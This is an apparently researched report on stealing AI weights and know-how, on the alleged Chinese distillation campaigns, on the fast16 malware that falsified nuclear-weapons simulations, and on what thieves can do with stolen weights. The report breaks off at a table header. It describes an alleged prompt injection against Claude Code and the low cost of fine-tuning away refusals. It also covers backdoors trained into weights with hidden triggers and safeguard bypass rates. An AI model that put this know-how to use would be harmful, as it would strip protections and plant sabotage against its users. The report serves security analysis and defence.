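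RAND gave a top-priority state operation a better than 80% chance of success on 20 of the 38 routes. The three routes on which an amateur has about an even chance are all mundane ones, namely software that nobody has updated, exposed passwords and social engineering. Nine routes, including an armed break-in and placing a spy among the job applicants, get the lowest score for the first three grades of attacker and a higher one for states, although RAND counts eight in its text.

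The experts agreed more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Their answers on bribery, physical entry and suppliers varied widely, and most considered the routes specific to AI very uncertain. RAND warns that its scores may be too low, partly because states reuse tools they have already paid for. A flaw that costs $500,000 to find may cost very little to exploit against the next target.

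### Know-how is harder to contain

Stealing a model's weights gives a thief one finished model, but learning how the developer made it may let the thief build its successors. In July 2026 RAND published a second study on this kind of knowledge, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It covers the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper, including model design, data cleaning, the training recipe, and methods for running the finished model efficiently.

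Better training methods can substitute for much of the hardware a developer would otherwise need. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were three years out of date would need more than 20 times as much computing power for the same result.

Know-how is still of little use to a thief without chips, data and good engineers, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they prefer. Anyone who had stolen the technique before it was published would have gained no model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

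Know-how is hard to protect because the same training recipe may be in source code, a design document, a chat thread and the memories of the people who developed it. Locking the code repository protects only one of these. Weights are also harder to steal because of their size, whereas some of the best ideas in AI are short enough to explain over the phone. Participants in the study's workshop said that even the attention mechanism, the central idea in the transformer design behind today's language models, could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party.

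The study lists 44 routes for theft, most of them carried over from the work on weights. The new ones include former employees, people reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation. The workshop participants worried most about people, including well-meaning employees who say too much at a conference. They thought an amateur could exploit several routes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

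This evidence is thinner than the first study's. It rests mainly on 20 experts, who met or sent in their views around a workshop in May 2025, and the researchers converted the experts' yes-or-no ratings into a five-point scale. An earlier incident at OpenAI is consistent with the experts' concern. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal forum at the company early in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

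### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer files

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied documents about the machines that train and run the company's models, but took no weights. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

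While Ding was copying the files, around June 2022, he was also discussing a job as chief technology officer at a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned from Google within two weeks.

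The upload would have been hard to spot by destination alone, because it is normal for a Google employee to send data to Google's cloud. The volume of data, the account's owner and Ding's outside jobs were better clues. Ding was one of the insiders RAND puts in grade 3, with few resources of his own but a great deal of access.

At trial, his lawyers argued that the documents didn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were turning Google's workplace rules into criminal law (Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026)). On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

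On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts of which he had been convicted. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were part of it (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a state talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. The judge upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

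On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives his fine as $2,500, but Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000, so one of them has probably added or dropped a zero. Xiang Li, who sold cracked engineering programs, was sentenced to 12 years in prison.

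In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, which consists of five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li

In another case, the alleged beneficiary is an American competitor. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had worked on its Grok models. The company alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop that July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. According to the complaint, he admitted taking files when xAI confronted him, and the company then found more that he hadn't mentioned.

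These are one side's claims in a civil suit and don't establish that OpenAI received or used anything. The alleged sequence would still be useful to a security team. A new job, a large share sale and a burst of copying could each be innocent, and different departments would normally see them, so someone has to connect them.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on answers from a stronger model, called the teacher. This doesn't require a break-in or a disloyal employee. The process usually takes five steps.

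1. The student's developer gets access to the teacher, usually through a paid account.
2. It writes a large set of questions that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing faults in computer code.
3. It records the teacher's answers and, where it can get them, the reasoning steps that led to them.
4. It discards bad answers. For computer code it can do this automatically, by running the code and seeing whether it works.
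5. It fine-tunes the student on the remaining examples, then tests the result and writes more questions where the student is still weak.

The fine-tuning works on one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Suppose the teacher's answer continues with the word "steel", and the student gave that word a probability of 10%. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, here about 2.3. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the error. If the probability rises to 50%, the error falls to about 0.7. After millions of adjustments, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, even on similar questions absent from its training data.

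The student has its own weights, which may differ in number and arrangement from the teacher's. It improves most in the areas the questions covered, and it has to be fairly capable to begin with. In the original form of the method, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word, which carry much more information than the word the teacher picks. Outside customers often see only the finished text, so they need more examples.

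A model's answers are cheap to buy. Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5 output was $15 per million tokens, so a billion tokens of answers would have cost $15,000, plus a smaller sum for the questions.

In 2024 RAND rated distillation among the less promising routes, with a 20–40% chance for a standard state operation and 40–60% for a top-priority one. It also said the score could change very quickly. Its scores measured progress towards stealing or mimicking the weights of a leading model, which is harder than copying some useful skills. The scores probably understated the risk from a competitor who wants only those skills.

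### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to count the exchanges, but it also competes with the companies it accused.

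OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned in a White House memo that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The most detailed government accusation came on 8 September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed or supported them.

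| Company | Alleged period | American models allegedly used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Moonshot AI | from mid-2025 at the latest | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude, Gemini |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 and its successors |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 |

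According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions. The agencies also accuse MiniMax of prompt injection, or planting text that an AI system takes for an instruction. They say MiniMax did this to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, treat itself as a MiniMax product.

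The NSA, CISA and FBI list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The dates don't fit for three of them. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, so DeepSeek could not have used them as a public customer by mid-2025.

The problem is larger for V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7 came out in February. Of the 12 models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller related model were available by then. The list also omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that DeepSeek designed R1 to match.

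The most likely explanation is that the agencies' end date is too early and that "R1 and V3" includes later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both during 2025. In that case, the campaign may be real and just carelessly summarized, but the list offers little support for the idea that distillation from these models explains DeepSeek's original success.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek had itself said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. At list prices, even 10 billion tokens from a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 would add only about $150,000. If DeepSeek did distil American models, it saved more by not having to pay for the research behind them.

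The presence of gpt-oss-20b on Moonshot's list is also odd because OpenAI released it as an open-weight model under a permissive licence. Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without deceiving anyone.

The broadest claim in the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is that distillation forms the "core" of the six companies' development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone can't establish it. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. However, a relatively small set of fine-tuning examples can have a large effect on a model, and DeepSeek describes a set of only about 800,000 for R1. The best test would be to train the same student model with and without the distilled answers and compare the results, but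 the advisory describes no such test.

The evidence that large-scale distillation took place is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much it helped the Chinese companies. Anthropic's counts and the agencies' separate accusation both indicate distillation on that scale, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies told them.

### Whether distillation is theft

China's embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. DeepSeek had given a narrower answer in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company told reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. Its answer concerned only OpenAI's models and the original R1, not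 the later campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies allege.

One can also accept the facts but reject the word "theft". Developers ordinarily use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and the NSA, CISA and FBI themselves call it legitimate and useful in research. A customer who distils a model has typically paid for the answers, and the owner still has its weights, source code and training methods. OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights it has in the answers but forbid using them to build a competing model. On this view, a company that does so has broken a contract but has not stolen anything. Critics add that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and are poorly placed to complain when others train on their models' answers.

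The argument is weaker when the customer lied to get access. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and the companies allegedly used false accounts and intermediaries to get around that. An owner may set conditions on who uses its service, and deceiving the owner to get around them is wrong whatever the customer later does with the answers. The harm also depends on scale, since someone who trains a small research model on a few thousand answers does the owner little harm, while a competitor who collects millions may take its customers.

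"Theft" therefore describes the alleged methods of access better than the training. Better security for the weights would not have stopped any of these campaigns, because the companies allegedly took only outputs that the models were designed to provide. An owner can limit this collection only by monitoring who its customers are and how they use the service, and every restriction it adds also affects honest customers.

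## What a thief can change in simulation code

Most of Xiang Li's customers only wanted to run the programs they bought. A state laboratory might also want to alter one, to remove the licence check, run it on a bigger computer or add physics that the vendor left out. A saboteur might want to alter one so that it gives somebody else wrong answers. Some of these changes require the source code, but others need only the executable, which every customer already has.

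| Change | With the executable alone | What source code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the licence check | Yes; criminals do it routinely | Very little |
| Move to other or larger computers | Only to machines of the same type | A version for almost any machine |
| Add physics or material models | Only where the vendor allows for it | Changes anywhere in the solver |
| Search for security flaws | Yes, slowly | A faster, more thorough search |
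| Plant false results | Yes | Errors that are harder to spot |

### Five kinds of change

Nothing in the court papers suggests that the crackers behind Crack99's titles had the source code for any of them. The licence check is separate from the physics, so a cracker can disable it without understanding how the solver works. A thief with the source code could delete the check, but the user would end up with much the same program.

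Moving a program to a different kind of computer is harder, because an executable works only with one family of processors and one operating system. It will usually run on a larger machine of the same kind. A state that builds supercomputers around its own chips needs the source code to compile a new version, unless it can accept slow emulation.

In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) argue that Iran's supercomputers open a way to move its existing programs to faster machines. They examined 157 Iranian scientific papers for computer modelling that could help a nuclear weapons programme, which Iran had promised to avoid in Section T of the 2015 nuclear agreement. Simorgh, the supercomputer they describe in most detail, reaches up to one petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second. But they don't report that anyone has moved a stolen program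 to it, and because Iran relies on Western chips, an ordinary commercial executable might run there unchanged. Much of the modelling in their survey, such as that in a paper on truck tyres, also has innocent uses.

LS-DYNA's customers can already add their own material models, so a thief needs source code only to change the parts of the solver that the vendor's interface doesn't reach. Gorwitz and colleagues describe a 2020 case in which an Iranian team edited SIN, an existing Fortran program, to add a model of how a shock sets off an explosive. One result came within 5.7% of the measured value. In 2021, a researcher at Islamic Azad University wrote software that ran an American particle-physics program automatically to extract data from it, which doesn't require altering the program.

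Security researchers regularly find flaws in executables, often by feeding them malformed input and studying the crashes. Source code speeds up the search, which is one reason the theft from F5 was serious for its customers. A flaw in a solver is usually less useful to an attacker because few solvers can be reached from the internet. But engineers open input models from suppliers and customers, and a malicious file could exploit a flaw in the program that reads it.

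A saboteur can make the last change, planting false results, without the source code. A tool called fast16 did this with only the executables, even though it meant finding one calculation among millions of machine instructions and altering it without crashing the program.

### How fast16 worked

Fast16 is the best-documented alteration of simulation software. Its developers compiled the known version between June and August 2005, according to timestamps in its files. The name became public in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools. Someone had uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, where hardly any antivirus product flagged it.

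Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found that copy in 2019. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, failed for years to work out what it did and then turned to AI for help, according to Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. They published the first analysis, SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), in April. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* identified the programs the malware altered and the kind of simulation it looked for.

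On an infected Windows computer, fast16 installed a driver, a low-level component that sat between the disk and every program that read from it. Once the user's desktop had loaded, the driver examined each executable on its way into memory. If the executable had a marker left by Intel's compiler, the driver compared it with 101 patterns, each a short sequence of machine instructions. When a pattern matched, the driver recorded an address or diverted the program to fast16's own code. It changed only the copy in memory and left the file on the disk intact, so reinstalling the program would not have helped.

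Symantec sorts the patterns into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN, a similar program that Ansys also distributes. The inserted code did nothing in most simulations, so an engineer who simulated a car crash on the same computer would have got correct results. In its main LS-DYNA routine, the code first checked whether the user had chosen one of three formulas for high explosives. It then waited until a certain quantity in the simulation had risen to five times its initial value and the density of the material had reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre (g/cm³). Uranium normally has a density of about 19 g/cm³. Symantec says uranium can reach 30 g/cm³ only under the shock compression of an implosion device, a nuclear weapon in which explosives squeeze the core.

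Fast16 also copied itself to other computers on the local network. SentinelOne points out that a second computer would then repeat the error and seem to confirm it. To avoid discovery, fast16 didn't spread beyond that network or install itself automatically on a computer with any of 18 security products.

### How large the errors were

In LS-DYNA, fast16 lowered the stresses, the internal forces per unit area with which the material resists compression. According to Symantec, stresses kept 100% of their true value at a density of 30 g/cm³ and only 1% at 60 g/cm³. If the percentage fell in a straight line between these points, it dropped by 3.3 points for each additional g/cm³. Even a simulation that stayed far below 60 g/cm³ would then give stresses that were too low, by about 3% at 31 g/cm³ and 10% at 33 g/cm³.

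For AUTODYN, Symantec lists four such lines, which varied with the version of the program. The same calculation gives quite different errors:

| Program | Values fall from 100% at 30 g/cm³ to | Error at 31 g/cm³ | Error at 33 g/cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 1% at 60 | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| AUTODYN | 42% at 60 | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| AUTODYN | 8% at 48 | 5.1% | 15.3% |
| AUTODYN | 10% at 47 | 5.3% | 15.9% |
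| AUTODYN | 10% at 40 | 9.0% | 27.0% |

The physicist David Albright, who co-wrote the study of Iranian papers, told Zetter that engineers would probably have seen nothing unusual in a graph whose values were 1 to 5% too low. The LS-DYNA routine produces errors of that size only between about 30.3 and 31.5 g/cm³. His remark therefore fits a simulation that just crosses the threshold, but Symantec's test went to 33 g/cm³, where the error is 10%. In the AUTODYN version where the error grows fastest, it passes 5% before the density reaches 30.6 g/cm³.

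Another routine was much cruder. When an input value was between 30 and 65, the routine cut the output to a tenth of its true value and kept it there for the rest of the run. The sudden drop would be hard to miss on a graph.

### What the engineers would have seen

Zetter reports that fast16 made the pressure in the uranium look too low to start a nuclear chain reaction, so a working design appeared to fail. The engineers might then have added explosives or reworked their mathematics to solve a problem that didn't exist. Albright thinks this would have wasted time and damaged morale. He doubts that the false results ever affected real hardware.

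Symantec's test suggests a more complicated effect. The solver uses the stresses to move the material at each step, so if they are too low, the simulated uranium compresses further than real uranium would, as Symantec found. fast16 then cuts the stresses even more because the density is higher, so the error could grow during the run. The pressure would look too low and the compression too high. A design might appear better or worse than it was, depending on which graph the engineers trusted, and Symantec leaves both possibilities open.

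Reversemode's earlier independent analysis, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, suggested that fast16 made a material seem stronger than it was, so that the real material would fail early. Reversemode presented this only as a guess and had no firm evidence of which program fast16 altered. Symantec's test shows the opposite effect, with the material seeming too easy to compress.

The pressure in a simulation follows from the material's density and energy by a formula the user has chosen, so an expert could have caught the error by recalculating a few points by hand. Symantec agrees that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies. It also found that fast16's developers seem to have added support for an older version of the software after a newer one. The engineers may have noticed a problem, blamed the newer version and gone back to the older one, which the saboteurs then targeted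 too. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that people still mostly trusted their computers in 2005. Running the simulation on a clean machine outside the network would have exposed the problem.

### Which programs, whose tool, what target

SentinelOne first named three likely targets: LS-DYNA 970, the Chinese structural-design program PKPM, and MOHID, which models the flow of water. It had searched a large collection of old software for the byte patterns and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more. But a short sequence of instructions can occur in unrelated programs, especially if the same compiler produced them. Symantec's identification is stronger because Symantec also explained what the inserted code did. The code checked the numbers that LS-DYNA and AUTODYN use for particular explosive formulas, and one routine looked for text found in AUTODYN. This leaves little reason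 to think that fast16 was meant to sabotage buildings or water systems, though Symantec says some patterns could belong to other simulation programs.

The evidence about who wrote fast16 is indirect. The NSA leak included a list of drivers that the agency's operators might find on a target's computer, to help them avoid clashing with other states' operations. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". That shows the NSA knew of the tool and didn't want its staff to interfere with it, which fits an American or allied operation but doesn't show who wrote it. In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) calls the tool almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. Zetter includes Israel and other allies among the possible authors.

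Schneier also says that someone used it against Iran, which is likely but less certain than he makes it sound. None of these analyses describes an infected computer in Iran. Albright thinks Iran was the target because of the timing, the access its creators needed and the focus on uranium, but says he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed it had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks a smaller programme continued, with computer simulations in place of physical tests, which would have made the simulations an attractive target. Symantec thanks Albright's institute for its help, so Symantec's findings and his comments to Zetter aren't fully independent.

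The Chinese security company Antiy responded to SentinelOne within days. Its report, *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), praises the technical work but disputes the claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Antiy is right, because SentinelOne counts from fast16's creation in 2005 to Stuxnet's exposure in 2010, but Stuxnet was already active by 2007 or 2008. Zetter adds that Stuxnet's developers registered internet domains for it in November 2005, so the two projects overlapped.

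Antiy's accusation of psychological warfare has less support. Antiy argues that SentinelOne timed its publication to intimidate America's opponents when talks with Iran were close to collapse, and points to SentinelOne's US government contracts. The timing and the contracts don't establish a motive, and Guerrero-Saade had been trying to understand the file for years. Antiy also has a grievance against SentinelOne, because a SentinelOne researcher had publicly criticised Antiy's work.

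Symantec's findings have since superseded parts of Antiy's technical argument. Antiy relied on SentinelOne's first list of targets and warned of collapsing bridges and dams. It also said the errors were often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, but an error of 3 or 10% shows up in the first two.

### What source code would have added

Nobody has shown that fast16's developers had stolen source code, and they could have learned a lot without it. The source code of DYNA3D, LS-DYNA's ancestor, had long been public, and a copy of the commercial program would have been enough to test their changes. They may also have had help from someone who knew the programs well.

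In the public analyses of fast16, the hard part of working from an executable was finding out what the numbers stood for. Reversemode recovered most of the arithmetic within days: a range where values pass through unchanged, a range where they fall in a straight line, and a level at which they stay. But it couldn't tell whether the values were pressures, times or something else, and doubted that anyone would ever find out. Symantec worked out within weeks that they were densities, after connecting the code to particular simulation programs. Source code often has descriptive names and comments that explain what its numbers represent.

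With LS-DYNA's source code, the saboteurs could have seen everywhere the program used the stresses and adjusted the related values to match, removing the inconsistencies that an expert might notice. They could also have found the right calculation in a new version by reading its source. They would still have had to match the executables on the engineers' computers, so source code wouldn't have spared them the work of supporting up to ten builds.

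A saboteur who can change the owner's source code as well as read it doesn't have this problem, because the owner would compile the false calculation into the next release and deliver it to every customer. That is why F5 checked its source code and build systems for alterations after its break-in. In a solver, such a change would be riskier for the saboteur than fast16 because thousands of legitimate users could notice it, unless it too affected only a very narrow class of simulation.

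Recovering source code from an executable is also getting easier. *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, September 2026) reports that Stuxnet source code, recreated from decompiled executables with the help of AI, had appeared on GitHub. But Stuxnet is much smaller than a commercial solver.

### What a stolen program comes without

A thief who has the source code still doesn't know which results to trust. The owner has spent years comparing the program's results with crash tests and other experiments, and often knows where they are accurate. The thief may find some test cases with the code, but the measurements behind them often belong to customers, as do many of the material values that users put into the formulas. Gorwitz and colleagues note that American and Russian tables of how materials behave under pressure are openly available, but that Iran would still have to verify them with its own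 experiments.

A state can overcome this with enough time and money. At least three Iranian universities have suitable gas guns, which fire projectiles at a sample to measure its response to a shock. The Iranian team that modified SIN also compared its results with measurements. A small company that stole a competitor's solver would find this much harder.

The thief also needs people who understand the program. User manuals are easy to get, but they explain how to run a solver, not why its developers wrote a routine in a certain way. Some of that reasoning may be in internal documents, which is why the theft from F5's engineering knowledge platform mattered, but developers never write much of it down. Sinovel solved this problem by hiring the engineer who knew the code. Iran's experience suggests that even skilled users can get stuck. According to Iranian documents that Israel obtained, Iran's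 weapons programme was struggling with design problems and insufficient scientific knowledge before 2003, although Iran had access to simulation software around that time.

Stolen simulation code can stay useful for years without updates, because steel and explosives behave as they did 20 years ago and an old solver that gave good answers then still does. Gorwitz and colleagues mention reactor programs that date back years and remain in use. A thief who changes the source code will find it harder and harder to merge in the owner's later improvements, even if they can steal those too. Without those improvements, the thief mainly misses speed, new features and corrections to faults that the owner has since found.

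Thieves can't ask the vendor for help either. A paying customer whose simulation gives pressures that don't match the densities can send the model to the vendor, whose engineers will run it on their own computers. A thief has to work out alone whether the mistake is in the input, the program or the physics, or whether someone has tampered with the results.

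## What a thief can change in stolen model weights

Customers of a leading AI developer usually don't have a copy of its model. They send questions to the developer's computers, which run the model and return the answers. The developer can record the questions, block some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers worldwide after an export control order. Disabling them would not have affected a copy on a thief's own computers.

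Some protections against misuse, such as filters that check questions and answers, run outside the model, so a thief who copies only the weights does not get them. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American AI-testing bodies, created a similar situation on purpose for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They switched off the safeguards around American models to measure what the models could do at full strength. Stolen weights still include the protections the developer trained into the model, mainly its refusals of certain requests.

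### What the weights allow beyond paid access

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but only on the developer's computers and under the developer's rules. A thief can fine-tune a stolen model on anything, including material no customer would want the developer to see. For example, a weapons laboratory could train one on its own simulation results and reports to produce an assistant specialized in the laboratory's work.

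Stolen weights also make it easier to distill a model, which means training a new model on its outputs. The thief can see the word probabilities, which outside customers often can't, and no one tracks how many queries the thief runs. A company that wanted to hide its use of a stolen model could distill it privately and release only the new model.

A thief can also compress the model. Developers often store each weight in two bytes. Rounding every weight to one byte or half a byte cuts the model to a half or a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality. A search for identical files would miss the compressed copy, but an owner who obtained it could still compare its weights with the originals.

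Finally, a thief could train hidden behaviour into the model and publish it under a new name. The model might write sound code for nearly everyone but insert a weakness into one particular kind of program. Fast16 worked on the same principle, but Symantec could read its instructions and find the condition that triggered it. Weights contain no such instructions, so an examiner has to rely largely on trying inputs, and may never try the right one. A saboteur could do the same with any open-weight model. Stolen weights would attract more users only while they outperformed the models people could already download.

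### How little it costs to remove refusals

Developers train a model to decline some requests only after it has learned most of what it knows. This later training leaves most of that knowledge in place, so further fine-tuning can make it accessible again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to make such safeguards resist tampering and reports that researchers consistently undid them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.

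The study's own attacks show roughly how much computing is needed. A run of nearly 10,000 steps on a small model, with 6.9 billion weights, took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so 500 steps would take about an hour. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Each step on K3 would need about 15 times as much calculation, so 500 steps would take roughly 30 chip-hours, which anyone who can run such a model can afford.

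A thief who only wants to teach a stolen model a new subject might also remove its safeguards by accident. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful topics. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models protected this way on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the protection soon failed.

A thief can get past some models' safeguards without fine-tuning. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai and got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their comparison is also a poor guide to stolen Claude weights, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards that operate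 outside it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model that refuses to explain something still contains the information. If the developer removes the material from the training data, the model never learns it, and a thief has nothing to recover. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of this. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full text and some on filtered text. They chose to filter out biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

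The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a small AI model to identify and keep harmless documents among those flagged in the final stage, which cut the share removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

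Measuring what the models did not know was difficult because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scored 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and in a second test had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

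O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with earlier safeguards. They point out that this is still not much training, since somebody equipped to run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to get, and note that the test questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce. This would delay an amateur much longer than a state weapons laboratory, which already employs the experts and may own the documents.

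Filtering also did not stop models from answering well when they were given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. These defences therefore only partly hinder a thief who has both the weights and documents with the relevant information.

For an owner, the larger drawback is that filtering has to happen before training, so it can't protect weights that already exist. It also takes knowledge away from honest customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer of a hosted model could give trusted users the missing material through a separate database. If the owner stored that database well away from the weights, a thief would have to steal both.

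### Why the cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro did so little

Moonshot applied the idea to a leading model in October 2026. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro with open weights, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

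| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But they removed only about a sixth of the 57 points K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, K3, so an attacker still gets a far better hacking tool than K3.

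One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. Leaving material out of that further training can't erase what K3 had already learned, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained from scratch. The subject matters too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Finding a flaw in a program depends much more on understanding programs in general, and a developer who removed that understanding couldn't sell a good coding model. K3.1 Pro is good at coding, coming within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

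Knowledge of weapons simulation probably falls somewhere between the two. A developer could filter out data on how particular explosives and metals behave in a warhead, but the mechanics are the same as in a car crash, and a model needs them to help engineers with solvers. The scores also don't show how much fine-tuning would restore the 9.5 points that K3.1 Pro lost.

### The hardware a thief needs

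To run a model at a useful speed, a thief has to fit its weights into the fast memory attached to AI chips. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes, which is too little, but two such servers have 2,256 and leave 256 to spare. Compression lowers the requirement:

| Bytes per weight | One trillion weights | Servers | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | Servers |
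|---|---|---|---|---|
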